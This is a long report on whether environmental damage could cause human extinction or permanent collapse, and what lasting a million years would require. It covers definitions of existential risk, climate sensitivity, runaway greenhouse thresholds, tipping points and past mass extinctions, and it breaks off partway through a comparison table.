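# Environmental collapse as a long-run existential risk, and what sustaining civilisation for a million years would require

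## The question and its terms

Human activity is warming the climate, clearing habitats and depleting soils, fresh water and ores. Most research on this damage covers the next few decades and measures losses of crops, homes, species and lives. A smaller body of work, most of it from this century, addresses whether environmental damage could end humanity or leave people alive with their prospects permanently ruined. It also addresses what it would take for humanity to last a million years.

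Writers on the first question have often used alarming words loosely. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at the University of Cambridge, complains that academic papers have called warming above 5 °C "beyond catastrophic" and warming above 6 °C "an indisputable global catastrophe" without defining either phrase. He points out that readers cannot tell whether either phrase was meant to refer to extinction.

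### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), limits the concern to premature extinction. Humans could well evolve gradually into a different species over a million years, but Greaves adds that this would not in itself be a loss.

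*Societal collapse* is a fast, lasting loss of political order, wealth and organisation in a society, often with many deaths. This definition follows *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on worst-case climate change. By Kemp's account, the philosopher William MacAskill reserves "civilisational collapse" for a society's loss of the ability to make most industrial and later technology. The end of the western Roman Empire was a collapse in the first sense but cannot be one in the second, because Rome had no industrial technology to lose. Two people who agree on what climate change would do can therefore still disagree about whether it could cause collapse, because they define the word differently.

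In this report, *global catastrophe* means the loss of a quarter of the world's population, with severe disruption of systems such as food. The threshold comes from Kemp and colleagues, who apply it to losses over years or decades. They also define "global decimation" as a loss of at least 10% with the same kind of disruption. With a little over eight billion people alive, the two thresholds are roughly two billion and 800 million deaths. A 10% loss has historical precedent, unlike a 25% loss, but Kemp and colleagues admit that both figures are partly arbitrary. Beard and Torres (2024) list several rival definitions in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field. One sets the threshold for global catastrophe at about 10%, and others include no number.

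An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the chance of one. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

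These definitions depend mainly on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *Existential Risks* (2002), separated endurable harms, which people recover from or learn to live with, from terminal ones, which kill their victims or cripple them permanently. He gave the thinning of the ozone layer as an example of a global but endurable harm. By the same reasoning, a famine that killed three billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom does count a collapse without recovery as existential, but he notes that anyone who proposes one needs to explain why people would never recover, since one might expect them to rebuild in time. Possible environmental reasons include a climate that no longer suits farming and the exhaustion of easily reached fuels.

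### Direct and indirect risk

Direct risk is the chance that environmental change itself causes the catastrophe. If the tropics grew too hot for staple crops and outdoor work, and people starved, those deaths would be direct. Indirect risk is the chance that environmental change causes the catastrophe by way of another event, such as a war. Suppose climate change brings a drought that shrinks a river shared by two nuclear-armed neighbours, and they go to war over the remaining water. The deaths in that war would be indirect.

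Indirect risk also includes blocked recovery. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that is dormant in good times, and warn that impacts a stable world could manage may become dire for the survivors of another disaster. In Kemp's invented example, the world has warmed by 4 °C by 2075, and after a huge hurricane hits New York, the NATO countries begin spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying inflames international tensions, and a nuclear war follows. The war stops the spraying, but its smoke chills the Earth at first. Once the smoke clears, the temperature climbs by 4.5 °C within decades. The few billion survivors face depleted fisheries, new diseases and an escaped smallpox strain. They cannot rebuild industry because their predecessors burned the cheap fossil fuels, and humanity eventually dies out.

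Kemp presents this chain as speculation, and it should be treated as no more than that. Every link is uncertain, and the whole chain is less likely than its least likely link. But a great many such chains are possible, and nobody has a proven method for estimating their combined risk. Kemp stresses this gap, which leaves room for very different views about indirect risk.

Much of the disagreement between Kemp and Ord comes from this distinction. By Kemp's account, Ord roughly estimated the direct impacts of warming and concluded that they would not make the entire Earth uninhabitable. Kemp rightly objects that this does not show whether warming could lead to extinction. Habitability is still a sensible test of direct risk, and a reassuring result leaves the indirect routes, where the evidence is poorest, still to be examined. Kemp would also stop asking whether climate change "is" an existential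 risk, because he thinks no single hazard is likely to cause extinction directly. He prefers to discuss the overall risk of extinction in a given period, with climate change as a possible contributor.

### The dispute over the word "existential"

Kemp's deeper complaint is that the usual definition cannot support scientific work, because what counts as humanity's potential depends on what a person values. Ord proposes reducing existential risk first and then settling what humanity should aim for in a "Long Reflection", a worldwide philosophical conversation that might last centuries. Kemp sees a paradox here, because people would have to protect humanity's potential before they could define it.

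His sharpest example concerns economic growth. Bostrom's fuller account ties potential to "technological maturity", meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. If humanity survives but never gets there, it has suffered "permanent stagnation", one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome (a group of scientists, officials and business figures), used a computer model that produced a global collapse whenever growth in population and industry went on unchecked. If the report was right, continued growth leads to catastrophe. But if people follow its advice and permanently hold their economies within ecological limits, they may never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom would also class as an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace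 the problem to the moral views behind the definition: utilitarianism (maximise total well-being), transhumanism (use technology to go beyond human biology) and longtermism (improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time). They argue that most people do not share this combination of views.

If a population fished and farmed within its means for a million years, many environmentalists would consider that a triumph, but Bostrom's scheme would classify it as stagnation.

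Kemp proposes separating the ethics from the science. Researchers would study the chances of extinction, collapse and mass death, and leave the value of different futures to another debate.

A definition based on extinction alone would leave out other outcomes that might be nearly as bad. In one of Greaves's cases, extreme climate change permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. In another, war or disease reduces the survivors to subsistence, and advanced civilisation never returns. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *expected value* of humanity's future. The expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. She suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be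 reasonable.

This version does not rely on technological maturity, so it avoids the growth example, but it still depends on values. Someone who thinks a smaller population living well is no worse than a larger one will not count a permanent fall in numbers as a catastrophe, and Greaves accepts that even the badness of extinction is controversial among philosophers. She suggests keeping the concept evaluative and using it to pick out events for separate, less value-laden study, which is fairly close to what Kemp wants.

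Kemp's case seems strong against Bostrom's use of technological maturity and weaker against the broad idea. His paradox can be answered, because people can know that extinction or endless destitution would rule out most of the futures worth having without first agreeing on which future is best. Unlike "extinction" or "a quarter of the population", the word "existential" implies a judgement about what has been lost, and some disputes over environmental risk are about that judgement.

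### Why a million years

A million years is far longer than the history people usually have in mind when they talk about civilisation. The table takes the age of our species from Beard and Torres, and the start date of large-scale farming societies from Kemp and colleagues. The other figures are rounded textbook values.

| Span | Approximate length | Share of a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of fossil fuels | 250 years | 0.025% |
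| Writing | 5,000 years | 0.5% |
| Farming | 12,000 years | 1.2% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 30% |
| Typical lifetime of a mammal species | 1 million years | 100% |

The last row gives the usual reason for choosing a million years. If humanity lasted about as long as a typical mammal species, it would have about 700,000 years left. The figure has also been used as a label for longtermism. Steele (2022), *Longtermism*, an article by the philosopher Katie Steele, ran under a headline about "the million-year philosophy". No calculation shows that a million years is the right figure to use. The astronomer Carl Sagan worked with ten million years, and the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years.

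A million years is shorter than Parfit's figure, and over that time the ageing of the Sun does not determine whether civilisation can last. But slow losses that a plan for the next century can ignore become serious. A field that loses a tenth of a millimetre more soil each year than forms beneath it will have lost a metre after 10,000 years, which is 1% of the period. Small yearly risks of disaster also accumulate. The moral case for caring about so distant a future is a separate argument.

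### From single hazards to systems

Scientists worried about human extinction long before the subject had a name, first over nuclear weapons and later over pesticides, population and nuclear winter. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its early members sorted risks by main cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or climate change, and tried to trace a path from each cause to disaster so that someone could block it. A second wave grew out of the effective altruism movement (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers) and brought funding, longtermist ethics and an interest in numerical probabilities. In a third wave, researchers from disaster studies and the environmental sciences have turned to how a shock spreads, which systems it breaks and why people fail to contain it. On this view, a modest shock that a sturdier society would absorb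 can do enormous damage to a fragile one. The three waves overlap, and many scholars have moved between them. The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), though some of those works mention the subject only in passing.

### What the evidence can show

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so researchers combine several kinds of evidence. Scientists use climate models, which simulate the physics of air, ocean and ice, to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause and whether any plausible amount would make the planet uninhabitable. The models are least reliable at the extremes, where poorly understood feedbacks, such as changes in cloud cover, matter most. They also do not simulate governments, so they cannot show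 whether warming would lead to war.

Rocks and fossils have the advantage of recording real events, with every feedback included. Geologists can use them to learn how hot the Earth has been and what died when carbon dioxide rose quickly. But the record is a poor guide to how many people would die, because none of the animals in those mass extinctions could plant crops or store grain. The comparison may also understate the present danger because, as Kemp and colleagues note, people are releasing carbon at a geologically unprecedented rate.

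Studies of harvests, heat and disease deal with people directly, and are strongest for conditions close to today's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has acknowledged that few researchers have quantified the global effects of warming of 3 °C or more. Kemp cites a survey by the journal *Nature* in which over 60% of IPCC authors expected at least that much warming by 2100, whereas under 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concerned such levels. Estimates for 5 °C or 6 °C therefore rely heavily on extrapolation.

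History and archaeology show how whole societies fared under stress, including how they fell and whether anyone rebuilt. But every past collapse was regional, so survivors could often move away or trade with neighbours, which might not be possible after a global collapse. Our species' long survival is also weak evidence that it is safe now. Baum (2022), a study of natural risks by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, finds flaws in the argument that natural hazards must be negligible because none has caused our extinction so far. For most of our species' history, humans were scattered foragers, and today's eight billion people, who depend on harvests and trade, are exposed in different ways.

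Experts and forecasters can combine all of this into a single probability. This makes their judgement explicit and easy to compare with others, but no one can check it against a record of past extinctions. Bostrom warns that the analysis behind a very small estimate may be wrong. Suppose a study estimates the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is one in a hundred. The possibility of a mistake alone adds ten in a million, so the overall risk is about eleven times the study's estimate.

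The evidence on the million-year question is thinner. Theorists can work out what lasting that long would logically require. Engineers and geologists can compare metal stocks and energy flows with demand, though over such a span the answer depends on guesses about technology. Historians can examine the longest-lived institutions, which have lasted a few thousand years at best.

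## Climate models and the habitability of Earth

To estimate how hot the Earth could become, climate modellers first use emissions to estimate the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, then use that concentration to estimate temperature. Uncertainty grows at each step.

### From emissions to temperature

People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The oceans and land plants absorb roughly half of it, and the rest raises the concentration in the air by about 2.5 parts per million (ppm) annually. The air held about 280 ppm before industrialisation and now holds nearly 430.

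Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the infrared radiation by which the Earth sheds heat. Each doubling has about the same effect, so going from 280 to 560 ppm warms the planet roughly as much as going from 560 to 1,120. Climate sensitivity, S, is the eventual warming from one doubling. For a concentration of C ppm:

warming = S × log₂(C ÷ 280)

At 700 ppm, two and a half times the pre-industrial level, the logarithm is 1.32. The planet eventually warms by about 4 °C if S is 3 °C, by 2.6 °C if S is 2 °C, and by 6.7 °C if S is 5.1 °C. The low and high values of S come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), an explainer by a climate scientist for the website Carbon Brief. They enclose the middle 90% of the 841 versions of a simple climate model that he ran. Uncertainty about the climate's response alone therefore leaves a spread of about 4 °C at a single concentration.

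The range extends further upward than downward because of feedbacks. Without them, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. If feedbacks account for a fraction f of the final warming, the total is 1.2 ÷ (1 − f), which is 3 °C when f is 0.6. The total falls to 2.4 °C if f is 0.5, but rises to 4 °C if f is 0.7 and to 6 °C if f is 0.8.

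Kemp and colleagues cite the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, 3 °C, and its "likely" range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C, and put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 18%. That looks high compared with Hausfather's set of runs, which other researchers calibrated to the same IPCC assessment. A smooth curve through the median and upper limit of those runs would give roughly 10%.

Warming this century can be estimated from total carbon dioxide emissions, because the two rise almost in proportion. The UN Environment Programme estimates that five more years at the present rate would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C, according to the official summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Hausfather's current-policy scenario adds about 2,800 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, which at 0.1 °C per 200 billion tonnes means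 another 1.4 °C. Added to the roughly 1.3 °C of warming so far, that makes 2.7 °C. His model gives 2.9 °C, partly because people also emit methane and other gases.

### Where current policy leads

Recent estimates agree closely on the central figure. The oldest estimate in the table comes from a 2022 review of climate risk written from a longtermist point of view. Each estimate is based on governments keeping their present policies unchanged.

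| Estimate | Most likely warming by 2100 | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 longtermist review | 2.7 °C | About a 5% chance of 4 °C |
| UN Environment Programme, October 2026 | 2.8 °C | |
| Hausfather, September 2026 | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C; about a 3% chance of 4 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7 °C | 2.2–3.4 °C |

The last row comes from the *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) by Climate Action Tracker, which judges that climate action has essentially stalled for five years. The central estimate has barely moved since 2022.

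For the very long run, projections of warming after 2100 matter more than the usual ones for 2100. The chance of 4 °C by 2100 is small, but in Hausfather's runs it grows to about 25% by 2150 and eventually to around 50% if emissions continue. In his highest scenario, in which governments roll back existing policies, warming reaches 3.3 °C in 2100, with about a 60% chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 and a 20% chance of reaching 5 °C.

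Older studies often used a much hotter scenario, SSP5-8.5, which assumed a century of expanding coal use and reached about 4.7 °C by 2100. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call its emissions "implausible", citing cheap renewables, climate policies and recent trends. Their paper, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, is the design document for the next round of climate modelling, whose top scenario has about half the cumulative emissions of SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap in warming between SSP5-8.5 and current policy to real progress, since the old scenario was never a likely outcome.

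This supersedes Kemp and colleagues' 2022 observation that the old top scenario most closely matched cumulative emissions to date. But they were right that emissions could still surprise us. Van Vuuren and colleagues treat plausibility as a subjective judgement, give their scenarios no probabilities, and assume for simplicity that climate damage does not disrupt the economies producing the emissions. Carbon uptake is also uncertain. Hausfather, in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, points out that with strong carbon-cycle feedbacks, a medium-low emissions path could produce the concentrations modellers normally expect from a distinctly higher one.

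### Burning all the fossil fuels

Policies can change over centuries, so the physical supply of fuel matters too. The 2022 review found estimates of one to three trillion tonnes of recoverable carbon in fossil fuels. Some earlier work had assumed five or even ten trillion, mostly coal, but included deposits that may never be minable. Burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At today's rate of emissions, the recoverable carbon would last about 90 to 270 years.

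If people burned all of it, the review estimated that the most likely warming would be 7 °C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5 °C. Reaching that point would take much better technology for extracting deep coal and a dramatic slowdown in clean energy, a combination the review described as hard to imagine. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, the doubling formula gives about 1,400 ppm for 7 °C of warming.

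### The runaway greenhouse

In a runaway greenhouse, a planet cannot shed heat as fast as it absorbs it, and warms until its oceans evaporate. Venus may have gone through one. Normally, a warmer surface gives off more infrared radiation, so a planet warms only until the energy it emits matches the sunlight it absorbs.

Water vapour can stop a warming planet from radiating more heat to space. Air can hold about 7% more of it for each degree of warming. At high enough temperatures, the lower atmosphere contains so much vapour that almost no infrared from the surface escapes. Only the upper layers still radiate to space, and their temperature hardly changes as the surface heats up. Outgoing radiation therefore levels off, at about 280 watts per square metre in some modern calculations. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that, the oceans boil away and the surface keeps heating until it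 is hot enough to glow.

Averaged over its surface, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. A runaway greenhouse would begin if it absorbed more than a moist atmosphere can radiate to space. Adding carbon dioxide does little to bring the Earth closer to this limit, because the limit depends almost entirely on water vapour and the amount of sunlight stays the same. The danger comes from a brighter Sun or from changes that make the planet darker, such as a loss of reflective cloud. The Sun brightens by roughly 1% every hundred million years, so it will probably not push the Earth past the limit for about a billion years.

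In 2012 the planetary scientists Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson reviewed the evidence and judged it unlikely that carbon dioxide could trigger a full runaway greenhouse effect, even in principle. Later calculations with better data on water vapour suggested that the threshold was easier to reach, but the lowest published estimates are still above 3,000 ppm, more than twice what burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would produce. Goldblatt and Watson warned that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly, and they could not completely exclude a shift to a much warmer climate short of a runaway.

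One possible state of this sort is the *moist greenhouse*. Today the stratosphere is very dry because rising air loses nearly all its moisture in the cold upper part of the lower atmosphere, where water condenses and falls out. If the surface warmed to around 60 °C, much more vapour would reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would split the water molecules, and the hydrogen would escape into space. The oceans would take hundreds of millions of years to disappear this way, but people would die of the heat long before.

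The most worrying threshold for this state comes from a 2016 simulation by Max Popp, Hauke Schmidt and Jochem Marotzke of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. The average sea temperature on their model planet jumped above 57 °C at about 1,520 ppm of carbon dioxide, close to the figure for burning all fossil fuels. But the planet had no land, and its behaviour depended heavily on how the model's clouds responded. Other models put the transition at much higher concentrations or find none. The Earth has also had hot periods, perhaps with carbon dioxide above 1,000 ppm, without entering this state.

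Most researchers therefore think fossil fuels cannot cause either kind of greenhouse. The 2022 review also treats a runaway greenhouse as the most plausible direct route from warming to extinction, so the direct risk is much lower without one.

### When low clouds break up

This reassurance is weakest where it depends on clouds. Wide sheets of low stratocumulus cloud cover about a fifth of the ocean at low latitudes and reflect much of the sunlight that reaches them. The sheets survive because their tops radiate heat to space. The cooled air sinks, which stirs the layer beneath and brings up moisture from the sea. More carbon dioxide and water vapour above the clouds weaken that cooling, and eventually the moisture supply may fail.

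In 2019 Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel simulated the breakup of cloud sheets over subtropical oceans. Global models divide the world into blocks too large to represent the turbulence in a cloud, so the team modelled a small patch of ocean and linked it to a simplified version of the surrounding climate. In the simulation, the sheet broke into scattered clouds when carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 ppm, and the extra sunlight added about 8 °C of global warming. The sheet did not re-form until carbon dioxide had fallen well below that level.

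Kemp and colleagues warn that concentrations could approach this level by the end of the century. This was reasonable under the old top scenario, which reached about 1,135 ppm in 2100. The new top scenario lies between two older ones that reached roughly 600 and 870 ppm, so concentrations would not approach this level this century in any scenario that modellers consider plausible.

Burning all fossil fuels over several centuries would raise CO₂ above 1,200 ppm, and the 7 °C estimate for that case does not include any cloud breakup. If the simulation is right, the worst case is nearer 15 °C. This is very uncertain, because the result comes from one patch of ocean, and the threshold rose when the team changed its assumptions about how quickly air sinks over the subtropics. Nobody has confirmed the result in a full global model. Better cloud simulations could do much to clarify the risk of extreme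 warming.

### The limits of the human body

A planet can remain habitable overall while many places on it become deadly. People shed heat mainly by sweating, and sweat cools the skin only if it evaporates. The *wet-bulb temperature*, which combines heat and humidity, is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. Human skin is at about 35 °C, so if the wet-bulb temperature reaches 35 °C, as it does when the air is at 45 °C and 50% humidity, a healthy person resting in the shade with unlimited water cannot lose heat and will die within several hours.

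Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber applied this limit to climate projections in 2010. They found that about 7 °C of global warming would create small zones that passed the limit at times, and that at 11 °C or 12 °C they would cover the places where most people now live. They considered 35 °C a generous limit, and later experiments supported this. In a heated chamber at Pennsylvania State University, the core temperatures of healthy young adults doing light activity began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of about 31 °C in humid air. Older people tolerate even less heat.

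So if all the recoverable fuel were burned, parts of the tropics and subtropics could reach the absolute limit, at which people could not survive a hot spell outdoors. With 15 °C of warming, most of the places where people live today would reach it. High latitudes and high plateaus would stay below the limit in both cases. Places that reached it would not necessarily be uninhabitable, because air conditioning would protect people wherever the electricity supply held.

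Kemp and colleagues instead use average annual temperature. Only 0.8% of land now averages above 29 °C, and about 30 million people live there, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, around two billion people would live in such places by 2070. That scenario is hotter than any in the new set, so the date is probably too early. Heat on this scale would also damage harvests and disrupt outdoor work long before it became unsurvivable.

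### Tipping points

Some parts of the climate may change abruptly or irreversibly. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the Earth system sustains itself. The standard example is Greenland's ice sheet, whose surface is cold partly because it is high, up to about three kilometres above the sea. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, and past a certain point the loss continues even if the climate stops warming.

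In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence for 16 such systems. Their estimates for five of them show how uncertain the thresholds are and how widely the speeds differ.

| System | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time to unfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3 °C | 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1–3 °C | 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2–6 °C | 100 years |
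| Abrupt collapse of northern permafrost | 4 °C | 3–6 °C | 50 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C | 1.4–8 °C | 50 years |

Warming under current policy would exceed the central estimates of the thresholds for both ice sheets. The faster changes have higher thresholds, but the lower limits of those estimates are close enough that nobody can rule the changes out.

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Rain and meltwater make the northern surface water fresher and therefore lighter, so it sinks less readily. The current also carries salt north, so when it weakens, the northern water becomes less salty, which can weaken the current further. A collapse would cool north-west Europe by several degrees or more and probably weaken the monsoons of West Africa and India.

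Two studies from 2025 together suggest that the deep northern part of the Atlantic overturning circulation could shut down while a weak, shallow circulation persists. Jonathan Baker and colleagues at the UK Met Office subjected 34 models to extreme greenhouse warming or large flows of fresh water. Some overturning survived in all of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean keep pulling deep water upward. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined models that ran beyond 2100 and found that the deep northern part shut down in 70% of high-emission runs, 37% of intermediate ones and 25% of low ones. Such a shutdown would harm Europe and the monsoon regions even if a shallow circulation survived. Modellers have since dropped the scenario used in the high-emission runs, so the 37% figure is more relevant. By comparison, the 2022 review cited model estimates of 1% to 5% at 4 °C of warming, and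 added that the models probably understated the risk.

A collapse of this kind would be a disaster for hundreds of millions of people, mostly through its effects on food supply. It would redistribute heat around the planet but would not make the Earth as a whole uninhabitable, so the existential risk it poses is mainly indirect.

### The Hothouse Earth argument

Tipping points could also trigger one another. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, for example, and a weaker circulation can leave more heat in the Southern Ocean, next to Antarctica's ice. In 2018 Will Steffen, Johan Rockström and colleagues argued that such a cascade might carry the planet to a "Hothouse Earth", a state 4 or 5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, with seas 10 to 60 metres higher. They suggested that the planet might cross a threshold at as little as 2 °C of warming, after which it would continue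 toward the hot state even if people cut their emissions.

"Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene" estimated that if people held their own warming to 2 °C, feedbacks such as permafrost thaw, forest loss and weaker carbon sinks would add about 0.5 °C by 2100. Reaching 4 °C or 5 °C would require slower feedbacks over centuries or millennia, which the paper did not simulate.

William Ripple and colleagues, including Rockström, restated the case in February 2026 in the journal *One Earth*. They argued that several tipping systems may be closer to destabilising than scientists had thought, and that uncertainty about the thresholds is a reason for caution because crossing them could commit the planet to the hothouse path.

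Climate models do not currently predict a hothouse state. In model experiments where emissions stop, the global temperature stays level to within about 0.3 °C over the following decades, because the oceans and land keep absorbing carbon, which offsets the delayed warming of the sea. If a self-sustaining rise had already begun at moderate warming, one would expect the temperature to keep climbing.

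Defenders of the argument reasonably reply that many of these models leave out ice sheets, abrupt permafrost thaw or the death of forests, and so cannot produce a cascade among them. This makes the models weak evidence against a hothouse, but it is not evidence for one. Kemp and colleagues present the hothouse as a "very worst case" and acknowledge that other feedbacks might dampen the change. The hypothesis deserves research money, particularly for model runs that simulate thousands of years, and it is a further reason to stay below 2 °C, but it does not justify a confident forecast. Even if it proved correct, a world 5 °C warmer would be far from the limits of habitability, though much worse for farming and for anyone trying to recover from another disaster.

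### How long the change lasts

Carbon dioxide leaves the air in stages. The oceans and land take up most of it within a few centuries. Over thousands of years, chalky sediments on the sea floor dissolve, which lets the water absorb more. The weathering of silicate rocks by rain removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years. David Archer, an oceanographer at the University of Chicago, calculated in 2005 how much fossil carbon would stay in the air at each stage.

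The table gives a rough estimate of the warming that would remain if people followed Hausfather's current-policy scenario to 2100 and then stopped emitting entirely. Total emissions since 1850 would be about 1.5 trillion tonnes of carbon. The table applies Archer's fractions to that total, and then the doubling formula with a sensitivity of 3 °C.

| Time after emission | Share still in the air | Concentration | Warming from carbon dioxide |
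|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 17–33% | 400–510 ppm | 1.5–2.6 °C |
| 10,000 years | 10–15% | 350–385 ppm | 1.0–1.4 °C |
| 100,000 years | 7% | 330 ppm | 0.7 °C |

The world would thus be about as warm in 10,000 years as it is now, and even after 100,000 years the warming would be about half of today's. A long-lasting civilisation could remove the carbon, but survivors of a collapse could not, and their descendants would live with the altered climate for hundreds of generations. The warming would also have some benefit. Andrey Ganopolski and colleagues found in 2016 that emissions of about a trillion tonnes of carbon would probably postpone the next ice age by at least 100,000 years, and an ice age would severely test farming societies too.

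Sea level responds more slowly than temperature because ice sheets take millennia to melt. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC found that emissions up to 2016 alone had committed the world to 0.7 to 1.1 metres of sea-level rise by 2300. If warming settled at 1.5 °C, the seas would rise by 2 to 3 metres over 2,000 years and 6 to 7 metres over 10,000. Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to pass 1.5 °C around 2030, so avoiding those rises would require cooling the planet afterwards. At 3 °C, close to where current policy leads, the IPCC projects a rise of 10 to 24 metres over 10,000 years.

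A sea-level rise of ten metres over 10,000 years averages a millimetre a year, slower than the sea is rising now. But much of the rise would come early, and it would not reverse on any timescale that matters to a city. Most of the world's major ports would have to move inland, some of them several times.

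## The geological record of hot climates and mass extinctions

The Earth has been much hotter than it would become under current policy. In 2022 Jessica Tierney and colleagues estimated that the surface averaged around 34 °C during a warm spell 56 million years ago, about 20 °C above the pre-industrial level. The oceans stayed liquid and mammals lived through it. Yet other large releases of carbon coincided with the worst extinctions in the fossil record.

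### Reading climate and extinction from rock

Geologists estimate past temperatures from chemical traces preserved in rock. Tiny sea creatures called foraminifera build calcium carbonate shells, which contain more of the heavy isotope oxygen-18 when the water is colder (isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass). Geologists estimate past carbon dioxide from boron isotopes in shells, which vary with the acidity of seawater, because seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs the gas. They can check these estimates against fossil leaves, because many plants grow fewer pores when carbon dioxide is plentiful. All these methods depend on assumptions about ancient seawater or extinct plants, and estimates of carbon dioxide in the distant past often differ by a factor of two or more.

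Palaeontologists measure extinction by recording which fossils disappear above a given layer. Most of the evidence comes from sea animals with shells, so the widely quoted extinction figures are extrapolated from animals that fossilise well.

Geologists date these events mainly from volcanic ash, which contains crystals whose uranium decays to lead at a known rate. For rocks 250 million years old, the best dates are accurate to within tens of thousands of years. Where there is no ash, geologists count layers that follow regular cycles in the Earth's orbit, or match fossils between sites. The results can be rough. The geophysicist Daniel Rothman, in *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (2017), compiled 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle, and only one had absolute dates for both its start and its end. His estimate that the disturbance accompanying the dinosaurs' extinction lasted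 26,000 years is the average of 8,500 years at one site and 44,000 at another.

A rock layer that took thousands of years to form can hide a two-century burst of warming. As *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* (2021) acknowledges, the fossil record therefore understates peak rates of warming, and the true rates are hard to recover.

### Two great releases of carbon

The end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, was the most severe of the "Big Five" mass extinctions. It coincided with the Siberian Traps, a series of vast eruptions in what is now Russia. Ying Cui and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 36,000 billion tonnes of carbon entered the air and sea, at up to 5 billion tonnes a year. Another team found that carbon dioxide rose roughly sixfold, to around 2,500 ppm, though with very wide error margins. Tropical seas warmed by 8 to 10 °C, lost oxygen and became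 more acidic. Gandhi, Lockwood and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeling the response of the marine carbon cycle to extreme CO2 injection* that between 80% and 95% of all life went extinct.

Life on land suffered too. In *Permo–Triassic boundary carbon and mercury cycling linked to terrestrial ecosystem collapse*, Dal Corso, Mills and colleagues (2020) modelled the mercury and carbon in rocks of that age and concluded that a sudden, massive pulse of decaying or burning plant matter best explained them. Afterwards, temperatures were high and the sea repeatedly lost oxygen. In *Earth system instability amplified biogeochemical oscillations following the end-Permian mass extinction*, Li, Lenton and colleagues (2025) attribute this to linked swings in the ocean's phosphorus and carbon. Ecosystems took about five million years to recover, five times the million years this report considers.

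The Palaeocene–Eocene warm period, 56 million years ago, was much milder for living things. Global temperature rose by 5 or 6 °C. In 2017 Marcus Gutjahr and colleagues estimated that more than 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon were released, mostly from volcanoes, at a peak rate of about 0.6 billion tonnes a year. Richard Zeebe and colleagues had earlier calculated that the rate was at most 1.1 billion tonnes a year. Between 30% and 50% of the foraminifera species on the deep sea floor died out, but most other groups show little or no extinction.

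| | End-Permian | Palaeocene–Eocene | Modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | 8–10 °C in tropical seas | 5–6 °C | 2.9 °C by 2100 on current policy |
| Carbon released (billion tonnes) | 36,000 | More than 10,000 | 1,500 by 2100 on current policy |
| Peak rate (billion tonnes a year) | 5 | 0.6–1.1 | 11.7 in 2025 |

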